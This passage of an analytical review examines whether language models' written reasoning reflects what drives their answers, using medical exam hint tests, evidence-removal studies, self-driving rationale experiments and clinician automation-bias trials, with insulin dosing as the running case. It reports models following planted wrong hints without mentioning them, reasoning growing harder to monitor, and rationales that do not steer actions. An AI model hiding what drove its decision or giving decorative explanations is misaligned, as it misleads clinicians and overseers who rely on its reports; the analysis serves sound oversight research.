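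A model can contain information without using it. Ye and colleagues conclude that this happened when they asked Gemma 2 which bracket should come next in a string such as "[{<>". A probe recovered the number of open brackets with 82% accuracy, yet the model got none of the answers right.

That conclusion may be too strong. In the printed examples, the reasoning text states the number of open brackets just before the point where the probe reads the activations, so the probe's success isn't surprising. The number also doesn't determine the answer, because the answer depends on which bracket needs closing. To show that a controller uses a piece of information, researchers would have to alter the activations that represent it and see whether the dose changes.

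### When the model needs its reasoning text

Some researchers think that hint tests make reasoning text look less useful than it is. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, so it's not surprising that the text often leaves the hint out. But in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues argue that if a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps, the steps have to appear in the text, where a reader can check them. Young cites Baker and colleagues' related argument that reasoning text can be useful for monitoring without being perfectly faithful, as long as it tends to reveal the behaviour that matters for safety.

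The editing tests give this view some support. Gemma 2 relied on its text for arithmetic but not for logic puzzles. In Somov and colleagues' study, the three largest models had gaps of only 6 to 13 points on chemistry marking, where the total depends on the list of items, but 22 to 35 points on fact-checking, which models can do well without a worksheet.

The argument doesn't cover influences that a model can act on without reasoning through them. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models with rewards for exploiting hints, the models mentioned the hints in their reasoning text less than 2% of the time. OpenAI also reports, in *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra* (September 2026), that reasoning text has become harder to monitor.

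A dosing model that is given glucose, target, sensitivity factor and insulin on board needs only a short calculation, which it may well do without writing anything. LLM-T1D also learned by copying a network that produces doses without any text. The argument is more convincing for a model that must work out insulin on board from six hours of partly worn-off doses, then adjust for a message about a late dinner and a sensor that reads high.

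Developers can find out whether a model needs its written reasoning by making it give the dose first and comparing the results. If the doses are just as good, the model didn't need the text. If they get much worse, it needed at least some of it, and developers can edit single steps to see which parts. But even a model that has to write out the whole calculation could add half a unit because of a note in the record and never mention the note.

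## What have those tests found in medicine and in other safety-critical work?

Most medical tests of faithfulness use exam questions, which have known answers and which researchers can reword and ask again as often as needed. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran several such tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, commercial models whose makers have all since released newer ones. It used 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the American medical licensing exam. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and asks for the diagnosis or the next step.

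### Removing a clue from the question

Each model answered in up to five steps and supported each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one of those quotations in the question and asked again.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the full question | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Accuracy with one quotation removed | 90% | 78% | 84% |
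| Removals that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Removals that spoiled a right answer | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Removals that corrected a wrong answer | 31% | 14% | 22% |

Only about one in ten removals changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' stated reasons often didn't drive their answers.

Their printed example shows why that doesn't follow. A six-month-old boy has "recurrent bacterial infections", pale skin, silver hair and white blood cells containing large pockets of microbes. Together these point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. The researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence says that he has been in hospital several times "due to his bacterial infections". The model could still read the clue, so we can't tell from an unchanged answer whether it used that clue.

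Even a thorough removal might not change the answer, because exam writers usually include several clues to the same diagnosis. A doctor who relied on all of them could still recognise this syndrome from the hair and the blood cells. The study didn't give doctors the same test, so we don't know whether 10% is low. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time can only give a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

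They also report that removing steps "more often helped rather than harmed accuracy", which would be strange if the models were using those steps. But the table shows that accuracy fell for all three models. The claim compares two percentages with different bases. For ChatGPT, the 31% applies to the 8 questions it first got wrong and the 5% to the 92 it got right:

right answers lost: 5% × 92 = 4.6 per 100 questions

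right answers gained: 31% × 8 = 2.5 per 100 questions

So removals did more harm than good, and the same calculation gives the same result for Claude and Gemini. (The study's text puts Claude's loss of accuracy at 1 point, but a table puts it at 8, which agrees with the calculation.) Only ChatGPT's gap between the two percentages is statistically significant at the usual level, and that gap depends on eight questions. A model's confidence is also likely to be low on the questions it gets wrong, so any change of wording might change its answer. In another part of the study, different instructions alone raised Claude's score on these 100 questions from 86% to 89%.

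Matton and colleagues avoided some of these problems in their medical test. They removed one clue at a time from 30 MedQA questions about patients and asked each version 50 times, so they could detect a shift in a model's answers even if its most common answer stayed the same. On the faithfulness score described earlier, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. All three scored lower than on the social bias questions, but the intervals are wide. Claude's runs from 0.01 to 0.59, so its explanations could have been anywhere from almost uninformative to moderately good.

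One of the questions is about a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses hospital meals. It asks for the best long-term treatment. The clue with the largest effect on Claude's answers was her mental state on arrival, when she was "alert and oriented", yet its explanations never mentioned this. They mentioned her vital signs every time and her refusal of treatment 96% of the time, though each had less than a third of the effect. A doctor reading those explanations would have a wrong idea of which finding to double-check. (The same sentence in the question also calls her anorexic, so a lot depends on which words the edit removed.)

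A dosing controller would be easier to test than a model that answers exam questions, because the correction formula shows how much the dose should change when insulin on board changes. The tester can also see a dose change of a tenth of a unit, whereas a multiple-choice answer reveals an effect only if it is large enough to make the model choose a different option.

### Following a wrong hint

The hint test gave a much clearer result. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question saying a particular option was correct, and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning with the answer. The table shows what happened when the hint was wrong.

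| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the hinted wrong answer | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanation mentioned the hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

The differences between the models in how often they followed the hint could easily be due to chance, but all three became far less accurate. Models that had comfortably passed the exam now failed it, and ChatGPT and Gemini gave medical reasons for the wrong answers without mentioning that those answers came from the hint.

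Claude mentioned the hint about half the time. It chose the hinted answer in about 80% of cases whether it mentioned the hint (41 of 51) or not (39 of 49). When the hint was right, Claude never mentioned it. It may have mentioned hints mainly when they conflicted with its own view of the case. If so, a mention would be a useful warning to a reader, but the warning was missing about half the time.

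These rates of acknowledgment are probably too low. The researchers searched for set phrases such as "based on the hint", so an explanation containing "the stated answer is B" would not have counted. They also looked only at the short explanation, and Young found that models mention hints far more often in their long reasoning text than in their final answers.

The hint was also very blunt. A model trained to follow instructions might reasonably treat "the correct answer is B" as information from someone who knows. Notes in a medical record are less direct and usually right, so a controller shouldn't ignore a line saying that a patient normally takes 2 units at this hour, but it should check the line against everything else. For the patient at 220 with 1.5 units still active, following that note would cause dangerously low blood sugar.

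Afolabi and colleagues also tested a subtler influence. They showed the models three solved questions in which the right answer was always B, then asked a fourth in which it wasn't. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. Gemini was right less often when the answer was B (80%) than when it wasn't (97%), the opposite of the expected bias. No explanation mentioned the position of the answers, but leaving out something that had little effect doesn't make an explanation unfaithful.

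*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) ran hint tests on a much larger scale, with 1,804 medical questions and seven models. The seven kinds of hint included a suggestion from the user, an appeal to clinical guidelines and a reminder of the model's supposed earlier answer. The open model QwQ-32B was best at acknowledging hints, with a faithfulness score of up to 84%. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy but scored only 20% to 30% for faithfulness. A language model from QwQ's own developer judged whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, and people checked a sample of its judgments.

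It's unclear what the 84% measures, but it is more likely a share of the cases in which QwQ switched to the hinted answer than a share of all hinted questions. The published formula gives the share of all hinted questions on which the model both switched and acknowledged the hint. By that formula, QwQ would have had to switch on at least 84% of all hinted questions, yet the study reports that it resisted hints better than average.

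This affects one of the main findings Ji and colleagues report, that reminding a model of its earlier answer rarely changes its final answer but makes its reasoning much less transparent, with faithfulness below 10%. If they used the published formula, a reminder that rarely changes the answer must score low on faithfulness, even if the model acknowledges it every time. If they counted only the cases where the model switched answers, the figure is based on few cases. Either way, the figure is weak evidence that the reminder made the reasoning less honest.

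The more accurate models also tended to be less safe, on a score that combines resistance to hints with acknowledgment of them. The correlation was −0.53, but with only seven models, one at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in five.

Some of these questions ask for a calculation, such as a drug dose, and accuracy on those ranged from 74% to 89%. These calculations are the closest any of these medical tests comes to insulin dosing, but each question stands alone, so a model never has to deal with the effects of an earlier mistake.

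### What doctors and patients thought of the answers

Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians and ten people without medical training rate the three models' replies to 30 posts from AskDocs, a forum where the public asks doctors medical questions. The raters scored every reply from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
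| Completeness (physicians) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Potential for harm (physicians, lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Logical consistency (physicians) | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Trustworthiness (lay raters) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Ease of understanding (lay raters) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness but almost none in logic. A logical reply can still be medically wrong or omit important information. The lay raters trusted all three models about equally. They found ChatGPT's replies the hardest to understand, though the physicians thought them the most accurate.

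From one reply to the next, lay raters' trust also correlated only weakly with physicians' ratings of accuracy for Claude (0.12) and ChatGPT (0.03), but more strongly for Gemini (0.47). These figures are rough because the study used only 30 posts and agreement among raters was only moderate. The researchers also limited the length of Claude's replies, which may have lowered their scores for completeness.

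The physicians judged whether a reply was accurate, complete, logical, suitably urgent and safe. These ratings are useful, but they don't measure faithfulness, because physicians can make them without knowing how the model reached its advice. The study's summary nevertheless describes them as assessments of faithfulness.

### Right answers without the evidence

A model can also do well on a medical test without using the evidence that its explanation would naturally cite. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested for this by replacing the right answer in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 questions. Bedi and colleagues argue that the change shouldn't matter if a model works out the answer from the patient's symptoms.

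It lowered the scores of all six models, most of them by a lot. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Llama 3.3, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 81% to 43%. The other three models lost between 26 and 37 points, though the paper's text and table don't match on which model lost how much.

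Bedi and colleagues suggest that the models rely on familiar patterns of answers. That may be part of the explanation, but the new question is also harder. A candidate can choose "reassurance" just by recognising it as sensible advice, but to choose "none of the other answers" she has to be sure that every other option is wrong, including any that a reasonable doctor might defend. Medical students would probably lose marks too, but the study didn't compare the models with people. It also scored only the models' answers, not the reasoning they had written out.

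Medical image models allow a more direct test, because researchers can remove the image. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked five versions of two chest X-ray models yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs), with and without the X-ray. They call an answer dangerous if it stays the same both when they reword the question and when they remove the X-ray. For one model, LLaVA-Rad, 98.5% of answers to questions from a Spanish collection met this definition. It answered 83% of the questions correctly, but always answering yes would have been right 81% of the time.

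However, the Spanish questions may be a poor test of whether a model uses X-rays. If a yes-or-no answer is wrong with the image and changes when the image is removed, the new answer must be right. The published accuracies then imply that the basic version of the other model, MedGemma, answered about 98% of these questions correctly *without* an X-ray and 42% with one. Always answering yes would score only 81%. The wording of the questions therefore seems to reveal many of the answers, unless something is wrong with the labels.

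An American collection is a fairer test because about half of its correct answers are yes, although it has fewer than 100 questions. Depending on the model, between 55% and 81% of the answers stayed the same without the X-ray. Even if a model read every X-ray perfectly, its answers would match the ones it guessed without the image about half the time, so the 55%, for basic MedGemma, is close to what we'd expect from a model that uses the image. The 81% is much more worrying. It belongs to a version of MedGemma that researchers had trained to give the same answer when a question is reworded, which a model can do by ignoring the image. But the same kind of training made LLaVA-Rad depend on the image more, so it doesn't always have this effect.

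Sadanandan and Behzadan also swapped in other patients' X-rays, and between 78% and 97% of the dangerous answers stayed the same. The models tended to be confident about these answers, so a hospital that screened out uncertain answers would have kept them.

The study didn't collect explanations. But if a model says yes with or without an X-ray, "the X-ray shows fluid at the base of the left lung" can't be why it said yes, even if there is fluid there. A developer could easily run the same test on an insulin controller by blanking out the recent glucose readings, or replacing them with another patient's, and checking whether the dose changes. A controller that had learned to give half a unit every evening would fail this test, even if its rationales described the readings accurately.

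### What nobody has tested yet

*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews the ways of scoring a model's clinical reasoning as of October 2026. Of the six aspects of reasoning it considers, faithfulness has the weakest coverage. It lists one clinical study that removes evidence to see whether the answer changes, by Afolabi and colleagues. Matton and colleagues did something very similar a year earlier, so there are at least two. A single reviewer screened the papers and didn't keep a full record of the searches, so the review may have missed others.

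Both studies use multiple-choice questions about a patient at one moment. Jiang and colleagues say the test has no version for free-text answers about a record that grows over time. They add that no existing test checks whether a model understands that a later entry can replace an earlier one.

Suppose a patient's record shows a 4-unit insulin dose at six o'clock, but a later entry says that the pump was disconnected and the dose was never delivered. At eight o'clock a controller writes, "2 units are still active, so no correction is needed." This rationale agrees with the first entry, and it could even be faithful, because the controller may well have used that entry. But the patient has no active insulin, and her high glucose goes untreated.

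The review does describe a test design that would suit dosing. MamaBench tests models on maternal and child health with 217 pairs of case descriptions. The cases in each pair differ in one detail that changes the correct diagnosis, so a model fails if it gives both the same diagnosis. For an insulin controller, the two cases could differ only in active insulin.

None of these medical studies tested a system that sets doses, and Sarkar reports no hint, removal or editing test of LLM-T1D. Li and colleagues came closest to such a test when they withheld meal details and written reports from a dosing model. Its score fell sharply, so the model clearly used that information. But the comparison measured only glucose control, so it can't establish whether the model's rationales accurately reflected how much it relied on the information.

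### Cars that explain their driving

Researchers have gone further with self-driving cars. Some driving models take in camera images and the car's recent motion, then produce a written explanation and a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. Researchers can change the explanation and measure whether the trajectory changes.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports such an experiment, in which researchers gave a model three different rationales for the same scene, one calling for emergency braking, one for a turn and one for hard acceleration. The planned paths were nearly identical whenever the model had either the camera images or the car's recent motion. In AlpaMayo-1.5, the rationale had no measurable influence under any combination of inputs. In OpenREAD, it had a small influence once the researchers removed the images. The researchers conclude that these models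 produce the rationale alongside the path, so the rationale is "functionally decorative".

The experiment shows that a passenger can't assume the car is braking for the reason on the screen. A planner that worked from its own reasoning would have to respond differently to three contradictory rationales, because at most one of them can suit a scene. This is true even though a car *should* ignore an instruction to accelerate towards a stopped lorry, wherever the instruction comes from. The experiment doesn't rule out that reasoning matters in a scene where the images leave two sensible options.

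*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* asks for less.

 

This 2026 study took scenes in which a driving model's explanation committed to moving left or right, and checked which side the planned path ended on. The stated direction didn't reliably match the planned one. When they differed, the explanation was wrong about what the car was going to do, which is a more basic failure than giving the wrong reason for it. Some mismatches may be harmless, because a car that moves into the right-hand lane on a left-hand bend still ends up to the left of where it started. A language model sorted the explanations into left and right, and it may have misclassified some.

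Developers have tried to use training to reduce the mismatch between a model's reasoning and its actions, and *Commit2Drive* (2026) lists several attempts. Alpamayo-R1's training rewarded agreement between the two. DriveMA names a manoeuvre before planning the path, and its training also rewards agreement between the manoeuvre and the path.

A model can earn such a reward by learning to plan the path its words describe, or by learning to describe the path it was going to take anyway. Both give the same score, but the words control the car only in the first case. Telling them apart requires changing the words and checking whether the path changes to match, as in the experiment with three rationales. If AlpaMayo-1.5 was trained the same way as Alpamayo-R1, whose name it shares, the reward didn't give its words any control.

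*XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes how its developers created training examples by adding reasons to recorded drives. They first worked out from the recording what the car did, such as slowing to a stop. Then they asked several vision-language models, which read both images and text, why a car might do that in this scene, and kept the reason that fitted best. The developers acknowledge that the same movement can have different causes. A driver may have braked because of a cyclist or because she was sneezing, and the recording doesn't include her reasons. LLM-T1D's training examples have the same weakness, because Sarkar's expert program supplied doses without reasons.

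Another approach is to compare the reasoning with the path while the car is driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) explains why this is hard. The reasoning refers to things in the scene, such as a parked van, while the path is a list of coordinates, so a monitor has to translate one into the other before comparing them.

*Drive the Thoughts* also describes a method that made robots more robust at handling objects on a table. The robot's software generates several possible movements and simulates the result of each. A vision-language model then picks the movement whose result best matches the written plan, so the plan helps determine what the robot does.

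### From steering to dosing

The experiment with three rationales would work just as well on an insulin controller. A tester could use the same patient data three times, inserting a rationale for giving no insulin, then one for half a unit, then one for 3 units, and compare the resulting doses.

We can't tell from the driving results how that would turn out. In the driving models, a separate component computes the path and can do so without using the text. LLM-T1D writes its dose in words, so a reason that comes before the dose could easily affect it. A single line of text easily swayed the medical models in the hint test, although that line was in the question and not in their own reasoning. But if Sarkar's plan for a real pump goes ahead, one model would set the dose and a separate process could produce the explanation. The explanation would then have no more influence over the dose than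 the driving models' explanations had over the path.

Either result would have a drawback. If the dose changes with the inserted rationale, a mistake in the rationale can cause a mistake in the dose. For example, a false claim that glucose is rising fast could cause low blood glucose. If the dose does not change, such mistakes do no direct harm, but the patient is reading an explanation that had no part in the decision.

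Checking the text against the action is easier with insulin, because a program can compare "1.5 units" in the text with the dose at the pump without interpreting a scene. Developers could also use the robot method by simulating several doses and choosing the one that best fits a written plan, such as "reach 110 by midnight and stay above 80". The quality of the choice would depend on how accurately the simulation represents that patient, and a bad plan would still lead to a bad dose.

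An insulin dose is harder to check in advance than a car's path. Before a car moves, software can check the planned path against the lane markings and the positions of other vehicles. No sensor shows in advance what 1.5 units of insulin will do to a patient who has been running and hasn't told the controller, and by the time her glucose starts to fall, the insulin is already in her body. *Commit2Drive* reports that driving engineers mostly rely on fixed rules outside the model when they want a guarantee. Sarkar's safety layer applies such rules to insulin, but they depend on an estimate of the patient's insulin sensitivity that day.

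## Do explanations help clinicians reject unsafe advice?

A doctor or nurse in a hospital might catch a dose that passes every fixed rule but is still wrong for the patient. The usual argument for showing them a rationale is that they can compare its reasons with what they know about the patient, and refuse the dose if the reasons don't hold up. The usual worry is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without looking for evidence against it.

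This bias can be large even among specialists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product seem reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

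### Unsafe doses in intensive care

The experiment closest to a dosing controller took place in a simulated intensive-care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 physicians each treat six patients with sepsis. Each patient was a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse. The physicians chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw an AI system's doses with four explanations, and then chose again. Finally, they said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

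The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI system. For two of each physician's six patients, they deliberately recommended far too much or too little of a drug. One of these unsafe recommendations was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

Physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The 83% rises to 92% if requests for a senior doctor's opinion are also counted. The study's summary compares that 92% with the 29%, which isn't fair because the 29% leaves out such requests. Physicians asked for a senior doctor's opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations, so they stopped or queried between 36% and 65% of them, depending on how often they did both.

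Even so, these physicians could clearly tell unsafe advice from safe advice. They may not do as well in daily use, because a third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe. Suppose one in 100 were unsafe and physicians behaved in the same way. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Only one stop in 36 would prevent harm, and physicians who kept finding they had stopped safe advice might stop recommendations less often.

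The explanations may have had nothing to do with the 83%. Every physician saw them, so the experiment had no comparison group without them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports that the safe and unsafe versions of a case carried identical explanations. A physician could notice that an explanation didn't fit an extreme dose, but the explanation itself contained no sign that the AI system had gone wrong.

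The experiment also tested spoken persuasion. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about stopping the dose. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave way and accepted an unsafe dose they had just refused, although the patient's condition had not changed.

### Where the physicians looked

Nagendran and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses to see whether physicians turned to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. The glasses worked for 19 of the 38 physicians. One explanation described in plain language how much better the AI system rated its chosen dose than the alternatives. The others gave the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most important pieces of patient data, and the three past cases that had most influenced the system.

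Festor and colleagues found that physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe recommendations and 75 for safe ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians also did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more after unsafe advice.

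The data are too limited to conclude that the physicians ignored the explanations. The rise from 75 to 94 is about 25%, not very far below the 37% rise for the whole screen, and Nagendran and colleagues calculated afterwards that they had too few participants to detect a difference of this kind. Fixations are also an imperfect measure of use, because a physician may see at a glance that an explanation doesn't fit the patient, or stare at it out of confusion.

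*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, did compare explained with unexplained doses. In it, 86 intensive-care doctors each worked through 16 sepsis cases on a computer. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, or an AI system's doses, with or without a list of the patient data that had mattered most.

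| What the doctor saw | Shift in fluid dose | Shift in vasopressor dose | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml/h | 0.04 mcg/kg/min | 83 seconds |
| AI doses alone | 90 ml/h | 0.05 mcg/kg/min | 79 seconds |
| AI doses with explanation | 85 ml/h | 0.05 mcg/kg/min | 83 seconds |

The shifts are relative to cases without advice. The AI system's doses clearly influenced the doctors, by almost the same amount with or without the explanation. Some doctors commented that the listed data didn't seem physiologically plausible as reasons for the dose. If this had made them distrust the dose, the explanation should have reduced the shift, but it hardly did.

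The study can't show whether the doctors moved towards better or worse doses, because nobody knows the ideal dose for these patients. It also tested a ranked list, which is a much simpler kind of explanation than a paragraph of reasons. But the result agrees with an experiment on choosing psychiatric drugs, cited by Nagendran and colleagues, in which explanations did not protect clinicians against deliberately poor recommendations.

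### Radiologists who read the model's reasoning

The best recent evidence in favour of written reasoning comes from diagnosis. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone. The other three received advice from GPT-4, by then an old OpenAI model, each in a different format: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of the five likeliest diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

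Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for experience and similar factors (p = 0.081). The list of five improved accuracy by only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

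Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped because radiologists could follow the steps and see where GPT-4 had gone wrong. If that is right, radiologists who saw the reasoning should have rejected more of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, counting the first diagnosis when GPT-4 gave a list.

| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
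|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, 30.4% of radiologists followed the advice with the reasoning, 30.6% followed the short answer, and 80.0% followed the list of five. The reasoning didn't make them better at rejecting wrong advice than the short answer did, and it looks protective only when compared with the list.

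The top half of the table supports the same conclusion. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the reasoning was faulty and 90.8% of the time when it was sound. If they had been checking the steps, they should have hesitated more when the reasoning was faulty. Perhaps they compared the diagnosis with the scan and paid less attention to the argument for it.

We can work out where the 7.2 points came from. The published percentages and group sizes together imply how many times radiologists agreed with a correct diagnosis from GPT-4:

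with reasoning: 340 of 460 assessments = 73.9%

with the short answer: 320 of 480 assessments = 66.7%

The reasoning group's 7.2-point advantage came entirely from cases in which GPT-4 was right. This is partly because GPT-4 did slightly better when it wrote out its reasoning, getting 16 of the 20 diagnoses right instead of 15. The radiologists also followed its correct diagnoses a little more often, 92% of the time compared with 89%. The reasoning group may have done slightly better on each wrong diagnosis, since it saw four of them and the other group saw five, but four cases are far too few to establish that.

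Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of GPT-4's own accuracy in two analyses. The first adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, and the reasoning still did better (p = 0.016). But this result averages over right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show that the reasoning exposed errors. The second kept only cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. The reasoning had no significant advantage in these cases, where accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 89.6% with the short answer and 95.8% with the list. These percentages are consistent with a set of eight cases, and they are so high that GPT-4 was probably right in all of them. If so, there were no errors for the reasoning to expose.

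The reasoning improved diagnoses in this experiment, which may be a good reason for a hospital to prefer it. But a radiologist who agrees more often with a model that is usually right will score higher even if they are no better at catching its mistakes.

The radiologists also had to do more than reject a wrong diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so the reasoning group must have scored below 80% overall. Since 73.9 points came from cases in which GPT-4 was right, the group can have found the correct diagnosis in fewer than a third of the cases in which it was wrong, even though it rejected about 70% of the wrong answers. Refusing an insulin dose is often easier, because a nurse who sees that 2 units is too much can withhold it and check again in half an hour. (Refusing is not always harmless. A patient who needs insulin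 and doesn't get it can also become very ill.)

### Text explanations that persuade

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, found that written explanations could make readers worse at spotting an AI model's errors. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, the model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and it was right 70% of the time. The suggestions came with a written explanation, a coloured map of the areas that most influenced the model, both, or neither.

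Across all the X-rays, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only the map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. The text did the most harm when it contained a lot of correct information. In one example, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave an explanation that radiologists rated highly. Participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong suggestions of this sort than if they had seen no explanation.

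Accurate statements in a rationale can make a wrong conclusion more convincing. A controller's rationale could contain two true statements, that glucose is 220 and that stacked insulin is dangerous, while the controller gives 2 units to a patient who needs half a unit. A reader who confirms both statements may feel she has checked the dose.

The harmful effects are modest, and Kayser and colleagues made many comparisons, so some of the effects may not replicate. The results may also depend on how the model wrote its explanations, since it chose the finding first and then generated text to support it. The study didn't test whether the explanations were faithful.

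The map worked best with text. When the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the suggestion (good with right, poor with wrong), participants who saw both were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation. A map shows a doctor where to look, and she can then judge the X-ray herself. But maps don't reliably reveal every fault. In a randomised study of clinicians published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested systematically biased models and found that explanations did not reliably protect the clinicians from the bias. Festor and colleagues likewise summarise earlier work on medical imaging as showing that explanations did not help physicians identify biased models.

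A biased model is harder for clinicians to catch than a single bad answer, because its advice can look sensible for each patient. Suppose an insulin controller gives children slightly too much insulin. Each dose might fall within the range a doctor would accept, and the error would appear only when someone compared many children with many adults.

### Trials with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

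Physicians who received three flawed recommendations out of six scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the three sound recommendations had the same effect in both groups, the gap on the three flawed ones was about 28 points, even though the physicians had been trained to look for such errors.

Automation bias may not explain the whole gap. The comparison group received correct advice on every case, so some of the gap may come from the other group missing out on correct advice. A third group working without ChatGPT would have shown how far the errors lowered physicians' performance below their unaided level.

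In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 doctors each diagnosed a patient with a rare blood disease without help, answered again after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and gave a final answer after reading the model's reasoning. The advice helped less experienced doctors but made no significant difference to specialists. When the suggestions didn't include the correct disease, doctors often failed to improve or got worse, even though they could read the reasoning before their final answer. Getting worse is more worrying than failing to improve, which is unsurprising when the model never mentioned the right disease.

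In a later trial, physicians did better when warnings accompanied the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a rating averaged from three language models of different families. Those who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

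Unlike a rationale, the traffic light doesn't depend on the adviser's explanation of its own advice. A similar warning would be easier to build for insulin. A separate program could recalculate the dose from the pump's records and show red whenever the controller's dose was much larger. However, the trial didn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. Three models that had learned the same mistake would also still produce a green light.

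### Do clinicians know which explanations help them?

Designers often ask clinicians whether an explanation was useful, which is much easier than planting errors and counting how many they catch. But the answers are a poor guide to how explanations affect clinicians' decisions.

In the X-ray experiment, participants preferred the written explanations to the maps on every quality that Kayser and colleagues asked about. They also thought the model was 17% less accurate with maps than with text, although the same model made all the suggestions. Participants were most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with the type of explanation they liked best.

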